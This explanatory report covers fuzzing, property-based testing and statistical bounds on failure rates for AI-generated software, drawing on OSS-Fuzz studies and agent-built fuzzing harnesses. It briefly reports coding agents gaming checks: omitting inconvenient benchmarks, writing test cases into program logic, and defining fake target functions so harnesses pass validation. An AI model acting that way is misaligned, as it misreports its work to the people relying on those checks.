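# Fuzzing, property-based testing, mutation testing, static analysis and proof as cheap checks on hidden software faults

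## Latent properties and what makes a check cheap

Fuzzing, property-based testing, mutation testing, static analysis and formal proof can find software faults that a person trying out the program would probably miss. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures. Property-based testing also generates inputs, but compares each result with a rule the programmer has stated. Mutation testing plants small faults in a program to check whether its tests detect them. Static analysis examines code without running it, and a formal proof shows by logical deduction that a program obeys a precise statement of what it must do. Programmers used all five long before language models could write software, but more code now reaches a working state without anyone having read it.

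### Building by trial

A coding agent is a language model that can plan a task, edit files and run commands with little human input. Someone describes what they want, the agent returns a program within minutes, and the person tries it and asks for corrections. In February 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for the loosest form of this. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 266 academic and practitioner sources and describes a loop of intent, generation, evaluation and refinement. In the strict form of vibe coding, people hardly read the code and accept or reject it mainly by how it behaves. *Vibe coding* (2025), which follows programmers through recorded sessions, lists much the same steps: set a goal, prompt the model, look over the changes, try them in the browser, and build the next prompt around whatever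 went wrong.

Suppose someone asks an agent for a small web application that records household expenses and exports them to a spreadsheet. They enter a few purchases, press the export button, notice that the dates are in American order and ask for a correction. Two rounds later, everything they look at is right. But a description containing a line break splits one row of the exported file into two, and changing the account number in the page's address brings up somebody else's expenses. Both faults were there from the first version, but the user has tried neither action. More rounds of the same kind are unlikely to find them, because each round corrects only what the user noticed in the last trial.

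In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025) collected 132 accounts of how people checked AI-generated code, mostly from blogs, forums and news articles. In 36% of them people only ran the program, in 18% they trusted the output without verifying it, and in 10% they left the checking to the AI tool. In 29% they tested or edited the code by hand. These shares probably exaggerate the problem for programmers at large, since the study left out experienced developers who critically oversaw the code. The participants in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) did test what agents gave them, and the paper also cites a study in which 75% of developers said they read every line of AI-generated code.

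Reading code can catch faults that a trial misses, but it takes more effort as the code gets longer, and agents produce a lot of code. In *Happiness U-Curve*, a keynote lecture at a programming languages conference, Kim (2026) argued that validation has become the bottleneck now that creation takes little effort.

### Faults that stay dormant

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three things that people commonly call "bugs". A fault is a flaw in the system, such as an export routine that doesn't handle line breaks. An error is the wrong state that the fault produces inside the system. A failure is a departure from correct service that reaches users. A fault is active while it causes an error and dormant otherwise, and many errors never cause a failure.

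A latent property is a software property whose violations rarely or never show in brief ordinary use. Two examples are that every possible description exports correctly and that users see only their own expenses. A fault's trigger region is the set of inputs on which it shows. The failure rate, p, is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution makes the program fail.

The distribution of inputs has to be stated because p depends on it. Descriptions with line breaks might make up one in five hundred of the entries that users paste in, but none of those that a developer types during a demonstration. An attacker searches for inputs that trigger the fault instead of drawing them at random, so the fault can be a security risk even if p is tiny under ordinary use.

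A missing feature is a different matter. If the application cannot convert currencies, the first person who wants to convert a currency finds out.

People also confuse latent faults with flaky tests. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) defines a test as flaky if it both passes and fails at least once in n runs on the same code under the same conditions. The line break that triggers the export fault is a rare input, but the program fails every time it receives that input. A flaky test's result changes while the input stays the same, perhaps because the test waits half a second for a server that sometimes takes longer, and the program under test may have no fault.

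Avižienis and colleagues call a fault solid if people can reproduce its activation and elusive if they can't do so systematically. They hold that most faults left in large and complex software are elusive, because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. Such a fault can make a test flaky, so a developer who dismisses the test as noise may be ignoring the only sign of the fault. Agents may make it harder to tell these faults from noise. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) used static analysis to look for signs of flakiness in tests from open-source projects, and reports an average candidate rate of 0.435 for agent-written tests against 0.301 for human-written ones. The agents' tests relied more on random values and on reading and writing files. These tests are only candidates until repeated runs confirm that they are flaky.

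### One input in a million

If a program fails on one input in a million, a test example drawn from the same distribution triggers the fault with probability p = 0.000001. Each example misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so the chance that at least one of 20 handwritten examples triggers it is 1 − (1 − p)^20. For small p that is roughly 20p, here 0.002%. A tool that runs 1,000 inputs a second needs 1/p inputs on average, or a million, which takes about 17 minutes. It has about a 63% chance of finding the fault within that time and a 95% chance within about 50 minutes.

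| Failure rate p | Chance that 20 examples catch it | Average time at 1,000 inputs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 88% | 0.01 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1 second |
| 1 in a million | 0.002% | 17 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000002% | 12 days |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.000000002% | 32 years |

Twenty test examples work well for faults that occur often enough for a user to notice them in an afternoon. The tool can find those that are several orders of magnitude less frequent, but even rarer faults would take it too long to find.

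All of this assumes an input generator that reaches the trigger region. A generator that produces only letters and digits will never produce a line break, and could run for a year without finding the export fault. Even a generator that can reach the region may give it very little weight. If a program fails only when a four-byte field holds one particular value, uniformly random bytes hit that value once in 4.3 billion tries, which takes about 50 days at the same speed. (Many fuzzers shorten such searches by keeping the inputs that reach new parts of the code.)

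Barr, Harman and colleagues point out in their survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that machine-generated inputs tend to come from a different distribution than the inputs a program receives in operation. This can help, since a generator may produce strange corner cases far more often than users do. It also means that the p in the table applies to the generator's inputs and may be different for users' inputs.

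The example also works only if something recognises the failure when it happens. Exporting a million spreadsheets does not help if nobody can tell which are wrong.

### The oracle problem

An oracle is whatever decides whether a program's behaviour on a given input is correct. In manual testing, the oracle is the person at the screen, who cannot judge a thousand results a second. Computers can easily generate inputs but have much more difficulty judging the results, which testing researchers call the oracle problem. Barr and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to 1978.

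An oracle can be compared with an imaginary "ground truth" that always gives the right answer. The oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An unsound oracle therefore misses some faults, while an incomplete one raises false alarms. In general, no oracle for a real program is both sound and complete.

A partial oracle can still be useful. The testing website DevelopSense gives the example of a program that computes cosines. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so a result of 4.2 is wrong, whatever the right value is. This check never raises a false alarm, but it is unsound because it accepts 0.3 when the answer is 0.7.

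A crash is the oracle that takes the least work. Barr and colleagues class it as an implicit oracle, one that needs no knowledge of what the program is for, though they add that even a crash can be acceptable, for instance in a system designed to find crashes. Kim groups crashes with hangs, runtime exceptions and memory-safety errors as weak oracles. These oracles would miss both faults in the expense application, which writes one row too many or shows the wrong person's data without crashing.

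A stated property, such as "reading the exported file back must return the expenses that went into it", works better here. It fails on the first input with a line break, and the programmer does not have to work out the correct file for each input, but someone does have to think of the property. Where a second implementation of the same task exists, a tool can run both programs on each input and compare the answers. If the answers differ, at least one program is wrong, but the comparison misses any mistake that both share. A proof needs no generator because it covers every input, but it establishes only the property that somebody wrote down.

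An oracle's verdict also depends on whose judgement it encodes. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) requires only an oracle that can decide whether a given test should have passed or failed on a given version of the program, but notes that one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's. The American date order was a fault to the person in the example but would have been correct for someone in Ohio.

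An oracle stands in for what somebody wanted, and a program can satisfy the oracle without doing what that person wanted. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper by the developers of the Qwen language models, describes every automatic verifier as a proxy for human intent. Gaming means passing a check without meeting the intent behind it, whether or not the agent does so deliberately. The paper reserves the narrower term "reward hacking" for cases in which the agent actively exploits a leak or a loophole. The broader definition can be applied without settling what a model was aiming at. Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, reports seeing agents omit inconvenient benchmarks and write specific test cases into the program's logic. Writing test cases into the program is easiest when the agent can see the tests.

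### Measuring cheapness

A cheap check gives a verdict within one round of work and requires little time, money and human attention. Speed alone does not make a check cheap, so the comparisons between tools use four measures.

Time to a verdict determines whether a check fits inside the loop. This matters for agents as well as people. Regehr finds that agents tend to kill slow tools too early or wait a long time for tools that will never finish. The cost per property is the computing time and fees needed to check one more property. A crash oracle adds almost nothing to this cost but checks the same general property every time, whereas each new statement about the program's meaning adds to it.

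False alarms take up attention, and a developer who sees enough of them will learn to ignore the tool. Genuine alarms take attention too. Barr and colleagues note that arbitrary generated inputs are much harder to understand than recognisable data, so a person takes longer to decide whether the output is wrong. The form of the report also affects how much attention an alarm takes. Regehr wants a compiler warning to name the column as well as the line, and a verification tool to produce a concise counterexample when a proof fails.

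The last measure is the human effort of setting up the check, which a vendor's demonstration rarely includes. Kim describes the testing of a new authorization system, software that decides who may do what. A generator of well-formed inputs cut the work of developing the test engine by 75% compared with a hand-coded generator, but the team still wrote about 80 property checks by hand.

### Properties without an executable oracle

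None of these tools can check certain latent properties. Regehr, who has spent most of his career building tools for software developers, uses the term "executable oracle" for any program that can judge an agent's work automatically. His March 2026 essay lists qualities for which he knows of no good executable oracle.

Regehr lists software architecture first, together with modularity and maintainability. His example is JustHTML, a parser for web pages that a coding agent built against a large existing test suite. The agent produced a poor architecture, and its developer had to guide it through the restructuring by hand. Researchers proposed metrics for modularity long ago, but Regehr doubts that they would give an agent useful feedback. A brief trial does not reveal a poor architecture either, because the problems appear only after many changes. Most of the comparable sources in the review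 by Siddeeq and colleagues report short-term gains in productivity and long-term losses in maintainability. The reviewers rate the evidence for both as weak because some sources report the opposite.

Needless complexity and duplication are next on the list. Regehr once asked an agent for a modest addition to a single-threaded program, and the agent also added an elaborate mechanism for coordinating threads. The code did what he asked, but he knows of no easy way to automate the judgement that half of it was unnecessary. Security is only partly on the list, because fuzzers find many vulnerabilities but may well miss misuse of a cryptography library.

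His remaining entry is the polish of a graphical interface, where he sees human oversight as the only general way forward, a view open to some dispute. The Qwen Team has built a judge, an AI agent that operates a generated web page in a live browser and scores its function, layout and visual quality against a rubric. The scores give a usable signal for training models. However, the team also describes judges based on language models as vulnerable to exploitation as the model being judged grows stronger. Crashes and failed proofs are much less vulnerable to this.

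## Fuzzing: many inputs and a general oracle

A fuzzer runs a program on as many inputs as the computer can get through and checks for crashes, the oracle that takes the least work. Miller and colleagues coined the term in a 1990 study of the reliability of Unix utilities. Purely random input seldom gets far into a program, because most programs reject malformed data almost at once. Modern fuzzers such as AFL++ and libFuzzer get further by measuring coverage, the parts of the code that each input executes.

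### How the loop works

Take a library that reads PNG images. Ding and Le Goues, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021), set out the coverage-guided loop as a short algorithm, which for this library would run as follows:

1. Someone supplies seeds, for example a few small valid images. These form the pool.
2. The fuzzer picks an image from the pool and mutates it, perhaps by flipping a bit or adding one to a byte.
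3. It runs the library on the mutated image and records which code the image reached.
4. If the library fails, the fuzzer saves the image and reports it.
5. If the library does not fail but the image reached code that no earlier input had reached, the image joins the pool. Otherwise the fuzzer discards it.

The fuzzer then returns to step 2, often hundreds or thousands of times a second, until the time runs out.

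Once a mutated image passes the width check, the fuzzer keeps it in the pool, so later mutations can build on that image instead of starting from the original seed.

A fuzzer produces bytes, but most code takes more specific input, so somebody has to write a harness, a small program that passes the generated inputs to the code under test. The harness for libpng, a widely used PNG library, loads the bytes as an image file and processes it. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), a paper on catching backdoors, points out that the harness's design determines which code the fuzzer exercises and under what conditions. If the harness only reads images, the fuzzer won't find faults in the code that writes them.

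Many serious memory errors do not crash the program. Heartbleed, a fault in the encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read past the end of a block of a server's memory, into areas that might hold private keys, while the server kept running normally. Sanitizers expose such errors by adding checks when the program is compiled. AddressSanitizer stops the program at the first out-of-bounds memory access and also reports memory leaks. Other sanitizers detect the use of memory that the program never filled, conflicts between threads, and undefined behaviour such as some arithmetic overflows.

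A crashing input may be full of bytes irrelevant to the crash after thousands of mutations. A minimiser removes pieces one at a time, reruns the program, and keeps each removal if the program still fails in the same way. ClusterFuzz, Google's system for running fuzzers on many machines, also discards duplicates and searches the project's history for the change that introduced the fault. The developer receives a small file that usually reproduces the failure.

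### A fault behind one 64-bit value

Suppose a program reads an eight-byte field and crashes only if the field holds one particular value. The field has 2^64 possible values, or about 18 billion billion. A fuzzer that tries a million random values a second would need about 585,000 years on average to find the crash.

Now suppose the program compares the field with the special value one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch. An input with the correct first byte reaches the code that checks the second byte. This is new coverage, so the fuzzer adds the input to its pool and can work on the second byte while keeping the first. If the fuzzer always changes the right byte, it needs about 256 random tries per byte on average, or 8 × 256 = 2,048 for all eight. If it picks one of the eight positions at random each time, it needs about 16,000 tries, which still takes less than a fiftieth of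 a second.

Coverage thus reduces the search from 256^8 inputs to 8 × 256, but only if the fuzzer can detect partial success. Compiled programs normally compare all eight bytes in a single instruction, so an input with seven correct bytes has the same coverage as one with none. Some fuzzers therefore split the comparison into smaller ones, while others record the values that the program compares and try them in the input. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, by a researcher at the company's Security Lab, names AFL++'s CmpLog as one tool that traces comparisons in this way.

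A checksum removes most of this help. It is a number calculated from a file's contents and stored with them so that a program can detect corruption. When the program opens the file, it recalculates the number and rejects the file if the two differ. If the fuzzer changes a single byte of the contents, the calculated number changes too, and the program rejects the file at the same line as every other altered file. The change therefore adds no new coverage, however close it came to the fault. The fuzzer also cannot easily adjust the contents to match the stored checksum one byte at a time, because a change that corrects one byte of the calculated checksum disturbs the others.

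With a 32-bit checksum, a random change passes the check about once in 4.3 billion tries, or once every 72 minutes at a million tries a second. The loop may need thousands of successful changes in a row. The fuzzer could work out the right checksum to store in one file, but the next mutation would make it wrong. The usual solution is to remove the check from the version under test, and GitHub puts this first among its preparations for fuzzing. An input generator that calculates the correct checksum for each file also solves the problem.

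### What continuous fuzzing has found

The largest body of evidence comes from OSS-Fuzz, a service that Google launched in 2016 to fuzz open-source software for free. Maintainers supply harnesses and build instructions, and Google supplies the machines. Five months after the launch, Chang, Arya and colleagues reported in *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) that the service was running 10 trillion inputs a day on 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs, including 264 potential security vulnerabilities.

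Ding and Le Goues analysed 23,907 bug reports from 316 projects, dated between May 2016 and October 2020. They grouped the common types of fault by what each puts at risk:

| Type of fault | Share of reports | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts, exhausted memory, null dereferences, stack overflows, memory leaks, aborts | 52% | The program stops or becomes unusable |
| Integer overflows, failed assertions, undefined shifts, division by zero | 23% | The logic is wrong, with varied consequences |
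| Reads outside a buffer, of uninitialised memory or of freed memory | 14% | Private data leaks |
| Writes outside a buffer | 2% | Attackers corrupt data or run their own code |

About half the reports therefore concern programs that stop or run out of resources, which matters more for a public server than for a tool on a laptop. Faults of the most dangerous kind make up 2% of the total, but that is still 438 faults.

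Fuzzing detected the median fault 5 days after the change that introduced it, and developers fixed the median repaired fault 5.3 days after the report. For comparison, Ding and Le Goues cite earlier work that found a median of 438 days between a vulnerability's introduction and its repair. The 5-day median makes fuzzing look somewhat faster than it is, because it includes only faults that the fuzzers eventually found.

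Some types took much longer. The median for timeouts was 32 days, excluding flaky faults and those that blocked further fuzzing. Ding and Le Goues suggest this is because coverage usually ignores how many times a loop runs. An input that makes a loop run a million times can produce the same coverage as one that makes it run twice.

The reports also take up developers' attention. At least 13% of the faults were flaky, and developers had left 86% of those unfixed, compared with 12% of the others. A fault that occurs constantly also stops the fuzzer from exploring the code behind it. ClusterFuzz labels such faults blockers, and developers took a median of 12 days to fix them, compared with 4 days for other faults.

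OSS-Fuzz has since grown a great deal. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, collected 72,660 reports from 1,201 projects, with 56,173 of the reports marked "fixed". *Raise or Check?* (2026) reports 1,320 projects as of August 2025.

Kilian and Ingram (July 2026) claimed in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz has a near-zero false-positive rate, unlike AI agents that scan code and report many faults that aren't there. Kilian and Ingram work at Google, which runs OSS-Fuzz. Their claim is plausible for crashes that anyone can reproduce from a saved file, but less so for crashes that occur only intermittently. OSS-Fuzz now attaches patches written by an AI agent, CodeMender, to some reports of memory errors in C and C++ projects. Google's engineers review the patches during the trial phase.

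### What years of fuzzing missed

A GitHub researcher audited popular projects that had long been part of OSS-Fuzz and still found serious faults. GStreamer, which the GNOME desktop uses to open media files, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when he found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. It had only two active harnesses, which covered about 19% of its code. By comparison, OpenSSL had 139 harnesses, and the compression library bzip2 had 93% coverage. Public statistics showed GStreamer's poor coverage, but nobody had acted on it.

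Poppler, a library for displaying PDF files, seemed much better tested, with 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage. The fault was in DjVuLibre, a separate library that handles an older document format. Two common document viewers that use Poppler install DjVuLibre by default, but the OSS-Fuzz build left it out. An attacker could take control of a victim's machine just by getting the victim to open a malicious file. Poppler's coverage figure could not have revealed the problem, because it measured only the code included in the build.

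Exiv2 reads and writes the descriptive data stored in image files. Continuous fuzzing found several vulnerabilities in it, but after more than three years of this fuzzing, other researchers were still reporting new ones, including two with 2025 catalogue numbers. GitHub's explanation is that people who fuzz media formats concentrate on decoding because it is the most obvious target for a malicious file. They pay less attention to the code that writes files, although websites and file converters run that code automatically on files from strangers.

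In all three cases the fuzzer missed the fault because it rarely or never ran the relevant code. Developers may not notice this when their project is enrolled in a fuzzing service. GitHub describes developers who tick fuzzing off a list and assume that Google is protecting them, even when their project no longer builds and so is not fuzzed at all.

More coverage would have helped here, and the researcher aims for over 90% before he tries anything else. But running a line of code does not test it with every value. His example is a small web server in which one function ran 1,910 times without failing. The function divides by a number that depends on a field in the request, and that number is zero when the field is 4,312. The first run covered all the code, so coverage could not guide the fuzzer toward other values. Tracing comparisons would not have helped either, because the function contains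 none. Some tools can trace the values used in divisions, and the researcher also wrote his own instrumentation, which treats different ranges of a chosen variable as different paths through the code.

Other faults need inputs too large or too slow for a fuzzer. One fault in the library libxml2 appears only with inputs over two gigabytes, while AFL limits inputs to about one megabyte by default. Another, in Poppler, appears only after the program increments a counter 2^32 times. The demonstration took 12 hours, while fuzzers often allow each run between 1 and 10 milliseconds. GitHub knows of no effective fuzzing strategy for either kind and recommends static analysis, symbolic methods or reading the code.

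### Ten minutes or thirty days

A fuzzing campaign of several weeks is too long for one round of work with a coding agent. OSS-Fuzz offers a shorter alternative, CIFuzz, which builds and fuzzes each code change, typically for 10 minutes according to *Not In My Git Yard*.

How much is lost depends on the failure rate p. The table assumes 1,000 inputs a second and a constant p:

| Failure rate p | 10 minutes | 24 hours | 30 days |
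|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 45% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.6% | 58% | over 99% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.06% | 8% | 93% |

Coverage guidance raises p during a campaign as the inputs in the pool get closer to the fault. A short session can also start from the pool that earlier sessions built, so ten minutes of fuzzing achieves more on an established project than on a new one.

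Advice on how long to run a fuzzing campaign varies widely. Shirai and colleagues cite academic work that recommends at least 24 hours, and an industry report that suggests at least a week and ideally 30 days. They also cite a study in which 15-minute sessions found critical bugs, and another that traced 77% of the bugs found by fuzzing to recent code changes. If most of these bugs come from recent changes, it makes sense to fuzz each change briefly while its author still remembers it.

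Their own analysis covers about 1.12 million sessions from 878 projects. Many of the faults already existed when the project enrolled, so detection rates were high in the early sessions. Coverage kept rising with more sessions. Faults were more likely to appear when coverage had risen or fallen, perhaps because changes to the code can cause either. When an agent has just written a program, all the code is recent and no earlier campaign has removed the easy faults, so a first run of a few minutes should find unusually many.

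Short runs also find a different mix of faults. Ding and Le Goues warn that a one-hour budget can favour certain fault types. In their data, the types that such a budget would often miss include memory leaks, which took a median of 1.8 days to detect, integer overflows (12 days) and timeouts (32 days). A sensible approach is to fuzz every change for ten minutes and run a longer campaign in the background. *Raise or Check?* discusses predicting which changes need the additional fuzzing.

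### Handing the set-up to agents

For a small project, the main obstacle to fuzzing is usually the difficulty of setting it up rather than computer time. Shirai and colleagues cite a survey of fuzzing experts which concluded that the difficulty of configuring and using fuzzers keeps ordinary developers away. Writing a harness means learning how to create the right objects, call functions in the right order and clean up afterwards.

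In 2023, Google began using language models to write fuzzing harnesses. By November 2024, these harnesses had added more than 370,000 lines of coverage across 272 C and C++ projects, SC Media reported. They had also found 26 vulnerabilities, including one that had been in OpenSSL for two decades, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*.

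In *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) built a system of five agents that study a library, write a harness, repair compilation errors, examine the coverage and improve the harness. On average, a harness cost $3.20 and took 10 minutes to generate. They tested the system on only seven methods from six popular libraries, all of which already had harnesses in OSS-Fuzz. The new harnesses achieved a median of 26% more coverage of the target methods. One existing harness never reached its second target because an earlier step failed on every input.

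The agents also had to decide what counted as a failure. Java methods raise exceptions for invalid input, but real faults can raise them too. A harness that ignores too many exceptions misses faults, and one that ignores too few reports false alarms on malformed input. In 12 hours of fuzzing, the harnesses produced 14 crashes, all genuine, caused by three previously unreported bugs.

In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a similar idea on a larger scale, with 243 functions in C and C++ projects. Within three attempts, their system HarnessAgent produced a valid harness for 87.7% of the C functions and 81.5% of the C++ functions, compared with 69.2% and 64.0% for the best earlier system. Each valid harness cost about $0.22 in model fees.

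HarnessAgent then built 1,854 harnesses for 11 current libraries. Fuzzing with each for an hour exposed 15 genuine bugs and 43 false crashes. The harnesses caused the false crashes by calling internal functions before the library was ready, releasing memory that the library still needed, or passing arguments that no real caller would pass. If the earlier price held, the harnesses cost about $400 in total, or $27 per genuine bug. That is very little, but somebody also had to examine nearly three false crashes for each genuine bug.

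The Java harnesses may have avoided this because they called public, documented methods, whereas HarnessAgent targets arbitrary functions whose requirements are often undocumented. Fourteen crashes in two libraries are also too few to show that the false alarm rate is near zero.

Yang and colleagues found a more troubling problem in earlier systems. When a model could not work out how to call the real function, it sometimes wrote a fake one and called that instead. The harness compiled, ran without crashing and increased coverage, but did not test the real function. When models had little context and the system did not check for fakes, 10 of the 56 GPT-5 Mini harnesses that passed validation contained them, as did 24 of the 61 from DeepSeek V3.2. HarnessAgent rejects any harness that defines a function with the same name as its target. Loose and colleagues guard against a related problem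 by counting coverage only while the target method is running, so an agent cannot raise its coverage by calling unrelated code.

Agents can also write input generators. Vikram and Padhye (2026), in *Fuzzing with Agents?*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 the source code of seven Java programs, among them a JavaScript interpreter and a bzip2 decompressor, and up to an hour to write a generator for each. The agent could run short fuzzing sessions and revise its work. Each generator cost between $7.54 and $12.84 on average, depending on the set-up. On four of the seven programs, the agents' generators covered significantly more code than human-written ones.

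Adding coverage guidance to the agents' generators then made almost no difference, with average gains between −0.1% and 2%, none statistically significant. For the human-written generators, the average gain was 40%. Much of this difference came from the decompressor. Its human-written generator produced random bytes, so the fuzzer had to work out the file format gradually through coverage guidance. The agent had read the source code, so its generator produced the correct header, compression tables and checksum fields from the start.

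This comparison measures coverage, not faults found, and random bytes are a weak baseline for a compressed format. On a library for Java bytecode, the human-written generator used the library's own tools for building valid files. The agents overlooked these tools and wrote raw bytes instead, and their coverage was 54% lower. A generator can also be too restrictive. One written for a compiler of a Python-like language made every method return a simple constant, which guaranteed a valid program but missed any fault that needs a more complicated return expression.

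### Fuzzing code that models wrote

Most of these results concern mature libraries written by human programmers. In *SAFuzz*, Yang, Inani and colleagues (2026) tested fuzzing on code written by a language model. They had a model solve 96 algorithmic problems, using 12 versions of the prompt for each, which gave 1,152 Java programs. Six of the versions were meant to encourage faults, for example by suggesting an inefficient algorithm. They identified the faulty programs by running the problems' official tests. Even with the ordinary prompts, between 27% and 35% of the solutions were faulty.

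SAFuzz has a model write a harness for each program and choose inputs likely to cause trouble, such as the largest the problem allows. A second component estimates how likely the program is to be faulty, using measures of its complexity and a model's assessment of risks such as overflow. SAFuzz skips programs with a low estimate and fuzzes the rest for a time proportional to their estimate. Of the programs SAFuzz skipped, 85.7% were correct, compared with 77.9% for GreenFuzz, an earlier system that relies on complexity measures alone.

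The test set contained 576 programs, 336 of them faulty:

| Method | Faulty programs detected | Share of all faulty programs | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fuzzing time for every program | 245 | 72.9% | 336.5 minutes |
| GreenFuzz | 232 | 69.1% | 242.9 minutes |
| SAFuzz | 226 | 67.3% | 141.3 minutes |
| Model-written unit tests | 163 | 48.6% | 68.6 minutes |
| SAFuzz with unit tests | 267 | 79.5% | 148.1 minutes |

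SAFuzz took less than half the time of fuzzing every program equally but missed 19 more faulty programs. That trade-off is reasonable for a quick check during development but less so before a release. When the researchers varied the time limit from 2 to 90 seconds per problem, most of the gain came at the shorter limits, so fuzzing small programs can be quick even if each gets the same amount of time.

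The unit tests matter more to the result than the scheduling does. SAFuzz checks whether a program runs too long, crashes, gives different answers to the same input or shows signs of arithmetic overflow. A program that quickly and consistently returns the wrong answer passes all four checks. Unit tests can catch such programs because they include expected answers, although on average 21% of the tests generated for a problem had the wrong expected answer. Adding unit tests took only seven more minutes in total, because programs that failed one needed no fuzzing. Fuzzing and unit tests together still missed 69 of the 336 faulty programs.

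## What a test run without failures shows

If a fuzzer or a set of random tests runs for hours without finding a failure, the run can show at most that failures are rarer than some stated rate. Even this conclusion depends on four assumptions that often don't hold.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose someone tests the expense application by generating n random lists of expenses, exporting each one, and checking that reading the file back returns the same expenses. Every list passes. If the program fails on a proportion p of such lists, and each list is drawn independently from the same distribution, the chance that all n lists pass is (1 − p)^n.

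Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean run. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n.

A million clean exports therefore put p below 3 in a million with 95% confidence, meaning that a program with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the run without a failure. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the program has no faults, and the bound never reaches zero, however long the run. For small n, the exact formula gives a slightly lower figure than 3/n. Twenty clean examples, if drawn at random, would only put p below 14%, so the program could still fail on about one list in eight.

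Whether 3 in a million is good enough depends on how often people use the program. A service that exports ten million lists a day could have 30 failures a day at that rate.

### Four premises

If the tester exports the same list a million times, the number of independent tests, n, is 1. A million slightly altered copies of one list give more evidence than a single test, but less than a million lists drawn independently.

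The bound applies to the distribution that the test inputs came from, which may differ from the inputs in real use. If the generator produces only letters and digits, a billion exports without a failure put p below 3 in a billion for descriptions of that kind. If line breaks make the export fail and one in 500 of the descriptions that users paste in contains one, the failure rate for users is over 600,000 times that bound.

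The generator's inputs need to match users' inputs only roughly. If no input is more than ten times as common among users as in the generator's output, the users' failure rate is at most ten times the generator's. But testers need to know roughly what users do, and the guarantee fails if there is even one common input that the generator never produces.

The 3/n bound assumes that the oracle detects every failure. If it detects only one failure in ten, whatever the input, the bound rises to 30/n. If it cannot detect a certain kind of failure at all, the run provides no bound for that kind. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives the example of an attack that gains extra privileges. A fuzzer might trigger the attack by chance, but would record a normal run unless it had a check for that specific kind of attack.

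The bound on the failure rate applies only if the developer draws new test inputs after the last change to the program. Suppose a developer runs a thousand saved inputs, corrects the program after each failure, and reruns the same thousand until they all pass. The final run shows only that the program handles those thousand inputs, and a program that had memorised the answers would also pass.

New inputs don't entirely solve the problem if the developer keeps trying versions until one passes. If twenty versions each fail on 3/n of inputs, on average one of them will pass a run of n new inputs. A coding agent can produce twenty versions in an afternoon.

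### Behaviours seen only once

The 3/n bound uses only the number of inputs and the absence of failures. Böhme's (2018) *STADS* framework ("Software Testing and Analysis as Discovery of Species") also uses what the program did on the inputs that passed. He borrowed the method from ecology. If many species appear only once in a sample of rainforest insects, the ecologists who collected it probably missed many others. In STADS, each input corresponds to one caught insect, and its species is whichever behaviour the tester tracks, such as the path the input takes through the code combined with whether the program crashes.

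Suppose 1,000 random inputs take eight different paths through a program. Four paths have 600, 300, 90 and 6 inputs, and the other four have one each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will take a new path is the number of paths seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs. Here that is 4/1,000, or 0.4%.

This works because four of the 1,000 inputs took a path that no other input took, and only those four would have found a new path if run last. If the next input comes from the same distribution, it should find a new path about as often, or about 4 times in 1,000.

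Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, an image library used in many browsers. AFL found no crashes, so its ordinary display gave little indication of when to stop the run.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs run | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken by exactly one input | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
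| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |

The first crash would count as a new behaviour, so the chance of a new behaviour is an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a crash. The estimate does not indicate how many faults remain or how serious they are. It also applies only to inputs that the fuzzer can produce from its seeds. The two harnesses for GStreamer covered about a fifth of its code, so the estimate could have fallen almost to zero even though no input had run the rest.

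For the 24-hour run, the 3/n bound would be 0.024 in a million, about 30 times lower than the Good–Turing figure. The two are compatible because the 3/n bound concerns only failures, and most new paths are harmless. Good–Turing has the advantage of showing whether the fuzzer is still reaching new behaviour, which matters a great deal if that behaviour changes later inputs.

The estimate can be unstable when few behaviours have appeared only once. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), a paper on the general statistical problem, warns that in small or fragmented samples modest random variation can change such estimates substantially. If the eight-path example had by chance produced eight single-input paths instead of four, the estimate would have doubled.

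Some researchers have doubted that tests can support any extrapolation. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme quotes the computer scientist John Rushby, who argued in 1992 that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, so similar loads have similar effects. Software is discontinuous, so a program may handle the input 4,311 correctly and crash on 4,312. Böhme replies that the newer statistical methods do not assume continuity.

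A test run without failures gives no reason to trust the program on any particular untested input, as Rushby argued. But if the tester draws the inputs at random from a fixed distribution, the run can still support an upper bound on the share of inputs that fail, whichever inputs those are.

### From fuzzers to users

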